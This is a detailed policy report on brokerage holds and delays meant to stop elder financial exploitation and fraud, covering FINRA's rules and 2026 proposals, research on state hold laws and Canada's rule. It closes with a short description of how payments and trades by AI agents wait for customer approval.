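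Nobody has measured how much harm holds do, either. FINRA acknowledged in 2026 that a hold could make a customer miss an investment or a deadline, or move her account elsewhere. It said that these effects would probably grow with the length of the hold, but that it could not gauge their size. NASAA has pointed to comments it received in 2015, when it was drafting the model act, about older people who split their pills or stopped taking prescribed medicines because their funds were delayed. These accounts are anecdotal, like FINRA's four successes, but they suggest that a mistaken hold can harm a customer's health as well as her finances, at least when the firm stops money she needs to live on.

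### Complaints, lawsuits and discipline

As of June 2021, FINRA knew of no reported complaint about a hold and no disciplinary action for misusing one, and the firms in its survey said they had reported no complaints. If firms often held legitimate payments, some customers would probably have complained.

This record is hard to turn into an error rate because nobody has published the number of holds. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event never occurs in *n* independent cases, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Zero complaints in 3,000 holds would suggest that fewer than one hold in a thousand leads to a reported complaint, while zero in 300 would be consistent with a rate as high as one in a hundred.

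Complaints about holds may also be hard to find. Firms report certain complaints to FINRA under Rule 4530, using codes for different kinds of problem. In 2020 FINRA had no code for holds and said it might create one if complaints appeared and seemed to be harming the protection of older customers. Creating the code first would have made more sense, because such complaints would then have been easier to notice.

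The clean record also predates the 2022 changes, which allowed longer holds and holds on trades. A customer whose firm blocks a trade for 11 weeks while the price falls has much more to complain about than customers did under the earlier rules. At least one dispute of this kind has since become public, because Larry Williams, the Edward Jones customer in Dallas, took his complaint to a newspaper.

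SIFMA wants FINRA to exempt complaints about fraud-related holds from reporting, or at least to keep them off individual advisers' records. The second request is reasonable. As SIFMA points out, the adviser usually doesn't decide whether to place the hold, and one who expects a mark on their record may hesitate to raise a concern. A full exemption would be a mistake because it would remove one of the few ways a regulator might learn that a firm was placing bad holds. FINRA could keep these complaints off advisers' records and still require firms to report them.

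Firms also face claims over holds they didn't place, as in the undecided California case against Morgan Stanley. FINRA accepted in 2026 that a firm may face complaints and legal action if it could delay a suspicious payment and chooses not to, and argued that this risk exists with or without a new rule. Court cases show only some of these claims, because customers usually have to take disputes with brokerage firms to arbitration and many claims end in private settlements.

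## What happened to reported exploitation in states that passed these laws

States passed their hold laws at different times, so researchers can compare places with and without one to see whether the laws reduce exploitation overall, which individual success stories can't show. Carlin and colleagues did this in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023, in what appears to be the only large study of the laws' effects. They found that once a state had a law, financial firms there sent the US Treasury fewer reports of elder exploitation than expected, a difference of about 15% of the average number of reports.

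### Comparing states with and without a law

Suppose firms in each of two states file 100 reports of elder exploitation a month. State A then passes a hold law and State B doesn't. Two years later, the monthly numbers look like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (new law) | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| State B (no law) | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Difference | | | −20 |

Reports rose by 30 in State A after it passed the law, but by 50 in State B, where the law hadn't changed. If State A's reports would also have risen by 50 without the law, they would have reached 150, so the law prevented 20 of them, or 13%, even though the total rose. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

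Reports rose across the country in these years. Umar said in Financial Planning's *Financial professionals have slowed the growth of elder fraud cases* that the results are "relative", meaning that reports grew more slowly in states with a law than in states without one.

The method assumes that reported exploitation in the two states would have followed parallel paths without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the paths were parallel before the law.

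In reality, states adopted their laws one after another. Carlin and colleagues compared the 30 states that had a law by the end of 2020 with the other 20 and the District of Columbia. In simplified form, they estimated:

reports in a county in a month = the county's usual level + that month's national level + β × (1 if the state's law is in force, 0 if not) + other factors

The county's usual level accounts for Los Angeles always having more reports than a rural county, and the month's level accounts for nationwide growth in reports. The other factors include the number of older residents and their incomes. β is then the average change in monthly reports after a law takes effect.

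### How far reports fell

The data cover 3,139 counties from January 2014 to December 2020. Firms filed an average of 1.3 reports of elder exploitation per county per month, but filed none in about 80% of county-months.

According to the full draft of August 2022, the average county had 0.186 fewer reports a month than expected once its state's law was in force, or about one fewer every five months. That is 14.3% of the average of 1.3 reports a month. *Financial Planning* gives 15.4% for the published article, which would be 0.2 reports a month if the average was unchanged. It describes this as a fall in one year, but the draft's 14.3% covers all the months after adoption, and the effect took time to appear.

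| Months since the law took effect | Change in monthly reports per county | Share of the 1.3 average | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.016 | 1% | No |
| 6–11 | −0.115 | 9% | No |
| 12–17 | −0.208 | 16% | No |
| 18–23 | −0.296 | 23% | Yes |
| 42–47 | −0.565 | 43% | Yes |

A delay makes sense, because firms had to write procedures, train staff and collect the names of trusted contacts. But the first-year fall could easily be due to chance. The largest fall, 0.565 reports a month, comes from the few states whose laws had been in force that long. The 43% figure overstates this fall, which is about 24% of the 2.4 reports a month in the average county by the end of 2020.

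The overall estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.092, so the fall could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 28% of the average.

Counting reports gives the most weight to populous counties, where a small percentage change can mean many reports. Carlin and colleagues therefore also estimated the proportional change, using Poisson regression, a method designed for counts. By this estimate, reports hadn't fallen by the end of the first year. They were about 14% lower by the end of the second, but this estimate wasn't statistically significant. Reports involving transfers of funds, the payments a hold is meant to stop, were about 27% lower by then, though the evidence for this was only slightly stronger.

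The estimate has grown from one version of the paper to the next. *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) put the fall in reported exploitation at 4% to 6%. Its data ended in July 2019, and a longer period should show a larger average effect if the effect builds up over time, which may explain the increase. The 2020 version also reported a 4.5% fall in personal bankruptcies among older people. That would have been important evidence that the laws protected people's finances, but the 2022 draft has no bankruptcy results.

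A fall in reports is therefore more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

### Whether the comparison states are a fair guide

The states without a law at the end of 2020 included New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois, Ohio and Michigan. If reports rose there after 2016 for an unrelated reason, such as better fraud detection at a large regional bank, the laws in other states would look more effective at reducing reports than they were.

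Carlin and colleagues found that reports in the two groups of states had moved in parallel for four years before the laws, and that leaving out any single state made little difference to the results. When they paired similar counties in different states, they again found that reports fell, though most of the declines were only weakly significant.

They also found no link between a state's decision to adopt the law and its earlier reports, its residents' ages or their incomes. But with just 51 jurisdictions, a test like this would detect only fairly strong relationships.

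A staggered comparison can also mislead when it measures a later adopter against a state that already has a law. If the earlier law is still reducing reports, the later one will look less effective than it is. Carlin and colleagues calculated that about 74% of their estimate's weight came from comparing adopters with states that had no law throughout the period, which avoids this problem. These comparisons showed a fall of 0.246 reports a month.

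The fall was only 0.024 when early adopters were compared with states that adopted later. Carlin and colleagues suggest that the later states' own laws were also reducing their reports, but that can't be the reason, because the comparison ends when the later state adopts. The fall is probably smaller because the comparison mainly covers the early months of each law, when the effect was still small. The main result depends heavily on whether states like New York and Pennsylvania show what would have happened elsewhere without the laws.

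NASAA lists laws in Nevada and New Jersey that Carlin and colleagues don't count, so two of their comparison states may have had a law for some or all of the period. If they did, and the laws work, the measured effect would be slightly too small.

### Whether crime fell too

A report is only a suspicion, so the number of reports can fall without any drop in crime. If a broker calls a customer's daughter and learns that a strange payment is for a new roof, the firm no longer has anything to report, and the count goes down even though no theft was prevented.

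Carlin and colleagues therefore turned to an FBI database of crimes recorded by local police. They counted financial crimes in which the victim lost money between 2010 and 2020, and compared victims aged 65 and over with those aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. The hold laws mainly protect the older group, whereas a change in how a state's police recorded fraud would probably affect both.

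The average state had 51 such crimes a month against people aged 65 and over. Relative to the younger group, this number fell by 3.9% of the average in the first year after a law and by 7.2% in the second, but neither fall was statistically significant. By the end of the fourth year the fall was about 22% and clearly significant, but again few states had a law that old.

Even the early figures may be too high. The draft's table measures the falls from the first six months after a law took effect, while the Treasury results measure them from the last six months before it. From the earlier baseline, the falls would be only about 0.9% and 4.3%. The comparison would also overstate the benefit if scammers had switched from targeting 70-year-olds to 60-year-olds.

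The 2022 draft reports a stronger effect on crimes with larger losses (above about $700). The number of these crimes did fall by more, but there were also more of them against older people to begin with. By the fourth year, crimes with larger losses had fallen by about 23% of their average and those with smaller losses by about 21%, though only the first drop was statistically significant. The abstract of the published article no longer mentions larger losses.

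The police data make it less likely that changes in reporting explain the whole fall in reports, but they don't establish that crime fell in the first two years.

### What a lower count can mean

If the aunt's firm holds the $60,000 wire her nephew requested from her account and he gives up, the firm must still tell the Treasury, because the reporting duty covers attempted payments of $5,000 or more. The most obvious success of a hold law therefore doesn't lower the number of reports. Carlin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see these cases and argue that their results may understate the benefit.

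The count does fall when the law protects the aunt, either because the firm intervenes sooner or because the nephew is deterred. If he is taking $2,000 a month and the broker phones her after the second withdrawal, the total may never reach $5,000. If he hears that she has named her daughter as a trusted contact, he may decide not to try.

Carlin and colleagues think deterrence partly explains the effect, because the effect grew over time. They argue that if firms had never used their powers, thieves would have noticed and the effect would have faded. That is plausible, but the gap between the two groups of states would also keep growing if they were drifting apart for an unrelated reason.

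Reports may have fallen because firms reported less of what they saw. Carlin and colleagues reply that the Treasury's requirements didn't change and that publicity about elder exploitation should have led to more reports. They found no fall in reports about insider trading or terrorist financing, which suggests that firms weren't reporting less in general. Elder exploitation reports also didn't fall at money services businesses, such as money transfer companies, which generally don't employ the brokers and advisers covered by the laws. This is their best evidence, because a general change in how people recognized or recorded elder exploitation would probably have affected those companies too.

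Some states started requiring firms to report suspected exploitation to adult protective services. Judy Shaw, a former president of NASAA, told the researchers that these reports are in addition to the ones firms send to the Treasury. A firm that sent only the state report would risk federal penalties, so firms switching to state reports probably explains little of the fall in reported exploitation.

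### Holds and trusted contacts came together

In slides from September 2022, Carlin and colleagues explained why they hadn't simply counted holds and calls to trusted contacts. A count would miss thefts the safeguards had deterred, and records of holds were often incomplete or unavailable. These are good reasons to measure exploitation instead. But each law introduced both powers at once, so a state that wanted to allow only the calls couldn't tell from this study whether they would be enough.

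The new duty to report to state agencies is a third possible cause. The 2020 version counted 15 states that required these reports and 11 that left them voluntary, so most of these laws can't show whether permission alone works.

### The small number of reports from brokerage firms

Standalone brokerage firms filed only 1.5% of the reports. Banks and similar institutions filed 72%, and money services businesses filed 26%. Carlin and colleagues say that most large brokerage firms belong to banking groups, so their reports count as bank reports. According to Financial Planning, the published article found a larger effect where more of the brokers and advisers worked for banking groups.

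By the end of the second year, monthly reports per county had fallen by 0.401 for banks and by 0.035 for standalone brokerage firms. The brokerage figure is hard to trust because these firms averaged only about 0.02 reports per county a month. Their reports could fall by 0.035 only relative to the growth that would otherwise have occurred.

The response about banking groups explains who filed the reports but only partly explains which kinds of reports fell. Transfers of funds account for only 0.050 of the overall fall of 0.186, so nearly three-quarters of it came from reports about cash, checks and other ways of paying. Yet in 25 of the 30 states, the laws didn't give banks as a whole any new power to stop a customer from withdrawing cash.

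*The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the published article by Rice Business, the business school of two of the researchers, adds that credit card cases fell significantly too. In the 2022 draft, Carlin and colleagues had used these cases as a comparison because brokers and advisers were less likely to deal with them. The laws might still have reduced them, if advisers noticed stolen cards while asking about strange transfers or if relatives who feared discovery stopped misusing cards. But we'd also expect credit card cases to fall if something other than the laws was reducing reports in those states.

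If the laws caused the fall, it should be larger in the five states whose laws cover all financial institutions. A separate estimate for those states would help to settle this, but the 2022 draft doesn't include one.

### Advisers, brokers and FINRA's national rules

Reported exploitation fell more where there were more brokers and advisers, as we would expect if they caused the fall. Carlin and colleagues found no fall in counties with neither, though these are probably small counties that had few reports to begin with.

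They also concluded advisers seem more effective than brokers. When they analyzed both groups together, the number of advisers per resident predicted a significantly larger fall, while the number of brokers did not. They suggest that advisers know their clients better because advisers tend to have continuing relationships and must put the client's interests first, while brokers more often handle single transactions.

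This result matters for FINRA's rules, which apply only to brokerage firms, but it is weak. Most advisers are also brokers, so the two groups mostly live in the same counties, as Carlin and colleagues caution. The estimates were 0.578 for advisers and 0.337 for brokers, each with a standard error of about 0.25. Only the adviser estimate is statistically significant, but the gap between the two is small enough to be chance.

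The study can't measure the effect of FINRA's rules directly. They took effect in every state in February 2018, so there was no state without them to compare against. After that date, brokerage firms in New York could place holds too, and state laws mainly added legal immunity, coverage of advisers and, in many states, reports to state agencies.

We might therefore expect state laws to have made less difference after February 2018. Carlin and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced monthly reports by 0.205 before that date and by 0.135 after it. The difference of 0.070 has a standard error of 0.193, so the data are consistent with the laws having stopped working altogether in 2018 or having become twice as effective. Carlin and colleagues take the lack of a clear difference as further evidence that brokers are less effective than advisers, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that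 conclusion.

Using only the data up to the end of 2017 avoids the overlap with FINRA's rules but leaves little data. The falls during the first 18 months of a law were below 0.06 reports a month and not significant. A large fall of 0.388 followed, but only the handful of states with laws in force by about mid-2016 could have contributed to it.

The study is indirect evidence about Rule 2165. It suggests that a package including holds can reduce reports of exploitation, but not that FINRA's version has done so.

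### Isolated customers

According to the published article's abstract, the effect was stronger where older people are more isolated. In the 2022 draft, Carlin and colleagues measured isolation by how likely two residents of a county were to be friends on Facebook, by the number of religious congregations per resident, and by an index of volunteering and other community ties. On all three measures, reports fell more where ties were weaker.

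Their explanation is that a watchful adviser matters most to customers who have nobody else looking out for them, unlike, say, a widow whose children visit every Sunday. If that's right, trusted contacts may not be the main reason for the fall, since the most isolated customers are the least likely to have anyone to name as a contact.

However, the 2020 version reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Carlin and colleagues reported then that the laws worked better in communities with deeper social connections, based partly on the finding that reports fell more in places with larger religious congregations. The underlying pattern may not have changed much, because the same number of worshippers forms fewer congregations when each one is larger, and the 2022 draft also found a larger fall where there were fewer congregations. If so, the researchers first took the pattern as a sign of close communities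 and later as a sign of isolated ones. The Facebook measure supports the later reading, but the reversal is a reason not to design a policy around this result yet.

Reported exploitation also fell more where advisers had wealthier clients. Those advisers may know their clients better, or thefts from wealthy people may be more likely to exceed the $5,000 reporting threshold.

### Whether advisers misused their powers

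A law that lets firms delay payments could also help dishonest advisers keep control of clients' money. Carlin and colleagues checked regulators' disciplinary actions against advisers who were also brokers and found no increase after the laws passed. Carlin said in *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a Rice Business Wisdom interview with two of the researchers, that customer complaints hadn't risen either.

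Like the clean disciplinary record under FINRA's hold rule, the study's results are better evidence about serious abuse than about honest mistakes. If a mistaken hold made a customer miss a house purchase, neither the Treasury reports nor the police data would show it. The study therefore measures a possible benefit of the laws but not their main drawback, the harm from mistaken holds.

### Evidence since the study

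No independent replication or published critique seems to have appeared by December 2026. Later publications rely mostly on the opinions of people who use or enforce the laws.

NASAA concluded from its 2020–21 review that the laws had been "overwhelmingly successful" at protecting investors. The review drew on feedback from regulators, law enforcement, firms and investors, and no state securities regulator reported systematic misuse of holds. The people consulted see real cases, but they can't know what would have happened without the laws.

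Banks have given similar answers about their own hold laws. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Foundation releases report on state hold laws* (2025) describes a survey in which more than half of the bankers in states with such laws had used them. According to American Banker's *Banks say hold laws are helping stop elder financial abuse*, 42 banks in the survey had used the laws, and one in New Hampshire credited its state's law with keeping a client from losing $30,000. Banks reported that customers brought a court challenge in 2% of cases, which would be a single bank if the figure means 2% of the 42 banks.

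Eleven more states have passed laws since the study's data ended, from Hawaii and Ohio in 2021 to Idaho in 2025. Researchers could now run a better test by applying the same method to those states, using Treasury reports and police records that Carlin and colleagues had not seen when they chose the method. Because FINRA's rules were already in force everywhere, the results would also show whether a state law still helps once every brokerage firm can place holds.

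## The 2026 proposals: holds of up to 145 business days and a short delay for customers of any age

FINRA wants to let brokerage firms hold an older customer's money for up to 145 business days, or about 29 weeks. It also wants to let them impose a separate two-week delay for customers of any age who seem to be targets of fraud, and refer to trusted contacts as "emergency contacts". FINRA published these proposals in January 2026 and received 26 comments by March. It filed a revised version with the SEC on August 13. The SEC's list of FINRA releases showed no decision as of November 23, so none of the changes is in force.

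### Holding a payment for 29 weeks

A firm can currently decide on its own to hold a payment for up to 55 business days, as long as it has reported the case to an authority. The proposal would add three extensions of 30 business days each.

Suppose the change is in force when the nephew from the earlier example asks for his aunt's $60,000, and the firm places a hold on Monday, January 4, 2027. If we ignore public holidays, the hold would end on March 22 under the present limit. The extensions would move that date to May 3, then June 14, and finally July 26.

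The January notice set three conditions for each extension. The firm must have made reasonable efforts to find out from the authority where the case stands, it must not have received a response, and it must still reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer. A message that leaves out the status of the case, such as an automated acknowledgement, doesn't count as a response.

If the authority replies, what the firm can do depends on the answer. If a caseworker says by phone that she needs until September, the firm can keep the hold in place beyond July. If she has closed the case, the firm can't use another extension, and its protection ends with the current period. A reply such as "we have opened an investigation" is harder to act on because it gives the status of the case without clearly asking for more time. It could leave the firm less able to extend the hold than if it had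 received no reply. The firm should ask the caseworker directly whether she needs longer and write down the answer.

An agency can already extend a hold with a phone call, so the longer limit matters mainly when the agency doesn't even call. FINRA argues that authorities need time to assess a referral and decide whether to investigate. Without the extra time, a hold could expire and a thief could get the money while the referral was still in a county's backlog. But the firm can't tell from the agency's silence whether its suspicion is right. The aunt could wait another 18 weeks because nobody had opened her file. If the money was really for a deposit on a room in a care home, the home would probably have let the room to someone else by July.

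The two main industry groups supported holds of up to 145 business days. The Financial Services Institute (2026) agreed with FINRA that investigations often outlast the present limit, and thought the three conditions would guard against misuse. SIFMA (2026) wanted firms to be required to contact the authorities only every 45 days, to spare agencies already short-staffed. It also encouraged states to consider allowing longer holds, which could keep state immunity from expiring before FINRA's safe harbor does.

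The American Securities Association, a trade group for regional financial firms, was more cautious. Its chief executive, Chris Iacovella, said in a statement that investors "who have done everything right" shouldn't have to endure "months-long freezes". According to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*, the group backed brief, targeted interruptions but warned against letting temporary holds become freezes in practice. This objection deserves some weight because it comes from the industry that would gain the power.

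NASAA also worried about customers who go without their money for months, and asked FINRA for evidence that firms need the extra time. FINRA didn't explain in January why it chose 145 business days rather than a shorter limit, such as 85 or 115. Some investigations last more than a year, so even a hold of 145 business days would expire before they finished.

### Who hears about the hold, and who decides

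Under the January version, the firm would have to tell the aunt and her trusted contact about the first extension, including the reason for it, how long the hold might last and how to reach the firm with questions. It could do so by phone. It wouldn't have to notify anyone of the second and third extensions, so the aunt might hear in March that the hold could last until July and get no further notice.

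NASAA pointed out that FINRA hadn't explained this difference, and that the reasons for telling a customer about the first extension also apply to later ones. That seems right. Calling the customer every six weeks would take the firm very little work compared with following up with an agency, and it would give the customer a regular chance to produce an invoice or explain the payment.

Bill Singer, another commenter, objected that FINRA had proposed no accelerated way for a wrongly frozen customer to get redress. He imagined a supervisor at a firm who sees "indicators" of cognitive decline in a customer. The customer denies any impairment, produces medical documents and demands the money. Under Rule 2165 such indicators wouldn't justify a hold without a reasonable belief in exploitation, but Singer's objection applies to any mistaken hold, and the lack of quick redress matters more as holds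 get longer. One solution would be to let the customer demand a review by someone outside the firm after 55 business days, with a decision due within a week or two.

FINRA also proposed letting a report to a federal authority satisfy the reporting condition. Many scams cross state lines, and both SIFMA and NASAA welcomed the change. However, a firm could report a case only to a large federal agency that rarely answers questions about individual referrals, and the lack of an answer could help the firm qualify for all three new extensions. Requiring a report to the state as well would reduce that risk.

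FINRA would also let more staff place holds. At present, only those in a supervisory, compliance or legal role can do so. FINRA would add specialists in protecting older investors or preventing fraud. SIFMA supported this because these specialists already investigate such cases at some firms. NASAA feared that a larger group of decision-makers would apply the reasonable belief standard less consistently, so that some customers would face needless holds while others went unprotected. It suggested that the specialists investigate and the existing group decide. That would keep a second person involved, though it might slow down an urgent case.

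NASAA also asked for a list of facts that can support a reasonable belief. It worried that firms might otherwise rely too much on a payment's size or how unusual it looked. FINRA has published some warning signs, but a fuller list would help most if it also included examples where a hold would be wrong.

### Canada's renewable hold

Canada's rule for securities firms, National Instrument 31-103, has included conditions for temporary holds since December 31, 2021. By contrast, section 13.19 of that rule, as adopted, sets no maximum length. Within 30 days of placing a hold, and in every 30-day period after that, the firm must either lift it or tell the client why it is keeping it. The firm must also review the facts as soon as possible after placing the hold, and reasonably often after that.

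These are calendar days, and 145 business days is about 203 calendar days. In that time, a Canadian firm would have to justify its decision to the client at least six times after the first notice. An American firm following FINRA's January version would have to give notice twice, at the start and at the first extension. A Canadian client could wait longer but would hear from the firm much more often.

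The Canadian rule also covers a client who lacks the mental capacity to make financial decisions, even if nobody is exploiting them. A Canadian firm could therefore hold the 82-year-old's order to put most of his savings into one small mining company if it reasonably believed that he lacked capacity. Rule 2165 gives an American firm no such protection. FINRA left this unchanged in January, explaining that it had not received enough comment on the question to decide.

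Canada's regular notices would be easy to adopt without the rest of its rule. Its lack of a maximum length for holds is riskier, especially in capacity cases, where a firm could keep renewing a hold every month while the client's family or a court worked out who should manage the money.

### "Emergency contact", and one contact for every account

FINRA would let firms use the term "emergency contact" instead of "trusted contact person", provided that their procedures and staff training give both terms the same meaning. SIFMA and the Financial Services Institute expected the more familiar term to persuade more customers to name someone.

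NASAA objected that customers already know the term "emergency contact" and usually associate it with illness. For example, a woman might name the neighbor who has her spare key and could drive her to the hospital. She might be horrified if her brokerage firm phoned that neighbor about an $80,000 wire transfer. The new term could lead more customers to name a contact, but it could also lead some to choose a less suitable person.

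NASAA wanted firms to explain the role clearly in writing, whichever term they use. A sentence beside the box on the form might be enough: "We may call this person if we think someone is trying to take your money." No one seems to have tested which of the two terms works better. A large online firm could do that in a few weeks by showing each term to a random half of its new customers.

FINRA's other proposed change deals with customers who name a trusted contact on one account but forget to name one on their others. With a customer's permission, a firm could apply one contact to all her current and future accounts there. It would also have to let her choose a different contact for each account.

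SIFMA supported the idea but objected to requiring firms to offer both options. It argued that a fraudster exploits the customer, not the account, so attaching the contact to the customer makes more sense for some firms. Other firms have systems built around accounts, and supporting both arrangements could be expensive. SIFMA asked FINRA to let each firm choose one.

NASAA was concerned that a customer's choice of contact could become outdated. A man might name his wife in 2027, divorce her in 2031 and open a new account in 2033, with his former wife automatically listed as the contact. NASAA wanted firms to confirm the choice when a customer opens another account, and at least once a year. It also asked for a way to verify that the person on the phone is the named contact before the firm discloses private information. An annual prompt at login would cost firms little, and it would do more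 to keep the contact useful than the proposed change of name.

### A delay for customers of any age

Rule 2165 does not cover healthy adults under 65. Yet people under 60 made 64% of fraud reports in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures that FINRA cites, although older people had the highest median losses. The proposed Rule 2166 would let a firm delay a payment or trade for any customer aged 18 or over if it reasonably believes that fraud has occurred, has been attempted, is under way, or will occur.

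FINRA defines fraud here as "a deceptive scheme perpetrated by a third party" that targets the customer and leads to a request for a payment or trade based on false or misleading information. The definition includes identity theft and account takeovers, in which a criminal gets into the account and gives instructions while posing as the customer.

This is narrower than financial exploitation under Rule 2165, which also covers intimidation and undue influence. If a man tells his 45-year-old girlfriend that he will leave her unless she gives him $30,000, he is pressuring her but may not be deceiving her, so Rule 2166 probably wouldn't apply. It would apply if he invented a medical bill to get the money.

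A firm could use either rule for a customer aged 65 or over. It could also use Rule 2165 for a younger adult who is temporarily impaired, for example by addiction or a short illness.

The firm would have two business days from the start of the delay to notify everyone authorized on the account and a trusted contact. It would have to tell them the reason for the delay and how to contact the firm with questions. The exceptions to this duty, the required training and procedures, and the protection the firm gets in return would be much the same as for a hold. The firm would also have to keep a record of any information it gave the customer about the suspected fraud. A regulator, agency or court could end the delay early or extend it.

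SIFMA objected to requiring firms to notify a customer's trusted contact. It wrote that fraud against customers in general is much more common than exploitation of vulnerable ones, and that firms resolve many cases just by telling the customer what they suspect. A 40-year-old who realizes within an hour that a caller was lying may not want the firm to tell his mother. SIFMA feared that such calls would annoy customers and make them less willing to name a contact, so it wanted the calls to be optional.

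Its argument is strongest for cases that end quickly. When a competent customer cancels the payment on the first call, the trusted contact has nothing left to help with. If he still insists on paying two days later, a call to someone he trusts could really help. FINRA could require firms to notify the contact only if the delay lasts past the second business day.

### Persuading the customer

A long hold under Rule 2165 mostly gives an investigator time to act, while the delay under Rule 2166 is meant to give the firm time to change the customer's mind.

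Suppose a 45-year-old engineer asks his firm to wire $90,000 to a cryptocurrency trading platform he found through an online friend. The firm recognizes the platform's name from other scams and delays the wire. A member of its fraud team calls him when he is away from the friend's messages, explains that these platforms show fake profits, and suggests that he try to withdraw everything he has already put in. If the platform demands a "tax" before it will pay, he may recognize the scam himself.

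During the delay the firm can also ask the receiving bank about the account, so it doesn't have to rely only on what the engineer tells it. FINRA's notice confirmed that the SEC's privacy rule lets firms share customer information with another financial institution to prevent fraud.

If the customer is still unconvinced when the safe harbor expires, the firm will probably send his wire. FINRA accepts this partly out of respect for his choice and partly because there may be no investigation to wait for. No equivalent of adult protective services has a duty to look into a healthy 45-year-old's investment, so a 29-week delay would mean many more phone calls but probably no investigation.

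FINRA cites a 2018 study by Kircanski and colleagues to support the idea of a pause. The researchers induced strong positive or negative emotions in older and younger adults and then showed them misleading advertisements. Participants who became emotionally aroused were more willing to buy the advertised items. NASAA cited similar research in support of the delay, and the FBI's "Take A Beat" campaign likewise advises people to stop and think before they act.

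The experiment makes it plausible that a pause helps, but it didn't test a pause. It measured what people said they would buy, and none of them had spent months in a romance with a scammer. A few days may be enough for a customer who panicked when a caller said her grandson was in jail. The same delay may help much less when a scammer sends the customer affectionate messages every morning and can use the time to coach her on how to answer the firm's questions.

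Account takeovers should be the easiest cases, because the real customer knows she never asked for the wire and doesn't need persuading. The firm only has to reach her through a phone number or address that the criminal hasn't changed.

### Five days or ten

In January FINRA proposed a delay of up to five business days. It had considered ten, which would give firms longer to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps arrange a meeting in person. It chose five because a longer delay could cost the customer more in missed investments and interfere more with her autonomy, but it asked for comments on the length.

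The Financial Services Institute suggested seven to ten days because its members had two practical problems. A customer in constant contact with a scammer may avoid the firm's calls, and a firm may need its compliance, legal and supervisory staff to agree before it decides what to do. The first problem is the better reason for making customers wait, since a firm can speed up its own decisions.

SIFMA asked for ten days or more, because some customers take over a week to respond and may not believe the firm the first time. It also called 60 days the most appropriate period, at least for some cases. Payments through the ACH network, which carries ordinary US bank transfers, can sometimes be recalled for that long. SIFMA didn't explain the connection, but a likely worry is that a fraudster moves stolen money into a brokerage account and withdraws it before the victim's bank recalls the deposit,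 leaving the firm with the loss. That problem is real, but it has more to do with the firm's own risk of loss than with the time needed to persuade a customer, and a separate rule for recent deposits would address it better.

FINRA's August filing doubled the limit to ten business days. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026) also treats this as the central change from January. Ten days seems a reasonable compromise if firms treat it as a maximum. The engineer would wait two weeks at most, and a firm that reached him on the first afternoon and learned that the payment was genuine would have no reason to continue the hold.

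However, the ten-day limit would apply only to the safe harbor. Some firms already delay suspicious payments for longer under their customer agreements, and FINRA wouldn't restrict that practice. SIFMA wanted FINRA to state this in the rule's text. A customer whose firm relies on its agreement might therefore face a longer delay without the notice and records that Rule 2166 would require.

The two rules could also apply one after the other. SIFMA asked how a firm could turn a short delay into a full hold if it discovered during the delay that the customer was vulnerable. If the full hold were counted from that point, the two together could last 155 business days, or 31 weeks. It would be simpler and fairer to count the days of the short delay toward the longer limit.

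### Whether firms should have to act

PIABA, a group of lawyers who represent investors, thought the proposals too weak. PIABA (2026) wrote that its primary concern was still the "permissive language" of FINRA's rules, which let a firm act when it reasonably believes a third party is behind fraudulent transactions but don't require it to. PIABA stressed that, besides losing money, older victims may have to delay retirement, cut back on health care or depend on relatives, and that some become severely depressed or take their own lives.

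FINRA has long replied that firms use holds more carefully when holds are optional. This argument is more convincing for a hold of several months than for a short delay. If firms had to hold every doubtful payment for up to 29 weeks, mistakes would do great harm. Requiring firms to pause for a day or two and speak to the customer would do much less harm when the firm was wrong, and it would leave the decision with the customer.

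Fear of complaints may discourage even firms that want to act. The Financial Services Institute reported that scammers have learned how the industry's complaint system works, and that some pressure advisers by threatening to have complaints filed. A complaint on the public record can be especially damaging in a small town. Like SIFMA, the group wanted complaints about good-faith holds kept off individual advisers' records. FINRA listed guidance on complaint reporting among its priorities for the last quarter of 2026, but the short description on its October agenda doesn't mention holds.

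### What FINRA changed, and what the SEC does next

FINRA gave firms the longer delay they had asked for. It kept the 145-day maximum despite doubts from NASAA and the American Securities Association, and it kept the 30-day steps that SIFMA wanted to lengthen. The new delay is still optional, although PIABA's main request was to make it mandatory. FINRA also kept the "emergency contact" wording and the single contact for all accounts.

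According to the title of its filing, SR-FINRA-2026-018, FINRA (2026) now also proposes to amend Rule 0150, which governs how FINRA's rules apply to exempted securities other than municipal bonds. These include US government bonds, so the purpose is presumably to ensure that firms can use the new delay for them too.

The public had until September 30 to comment to the SEC, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026). FINRA's agenda of October 12 still listed the filing as pending. In the releases on its list from October 15 to November 23, the SEC did not approve the filing, question it or extend the time for a decision.

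The SEC normally has 45 days after a proposal appears in the Federal Register to approve it, reject it or open proceedings, and it can extend this to 90. Comment periods for FINRA filings usually last 21 days, which suggests that this one appeared around September 9. The first deadline would then have passed in late October, so by October 15 the SEC had probably extended it, or FINRA had agreed to wait. The 90 days would end around December 8, 2026. If the SEC opens proceedings by then instead of deciding, it would generally have up to 240 days from publication, until early May 2027.

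## How AI agents' payments and trades are paused for human approval today

In late 2026, a customer who lets an AI agent spend or trade can usually choose whether it asks before each action or acts alone within limits the customer set earlier. If it asks, the action waits at an approval step until a human allows or refuses it. This section covers the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for agents' purchases that Google started, and the services for agents at two brokerage firms, Robinhood and Interactive Brokers. In all three, the customer gives the approval, and both brokerage firms make the customer responsible for what the agent does.

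### Signing for a purchase in advance

The payments company Worldline explains AP2 with an example similar to this one. A man wants a pair of limited-edition sneakers that go on sale next Tuesday, and he will pay up to €250.

If a shopper is at his computer when a sale opens, his agent can fill a cart and show him the final price. He approves the purchase by signing two digital documents called mandates. According to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) specification, the checkout mandate secures what he is buying and the payment mandate secures the payment.

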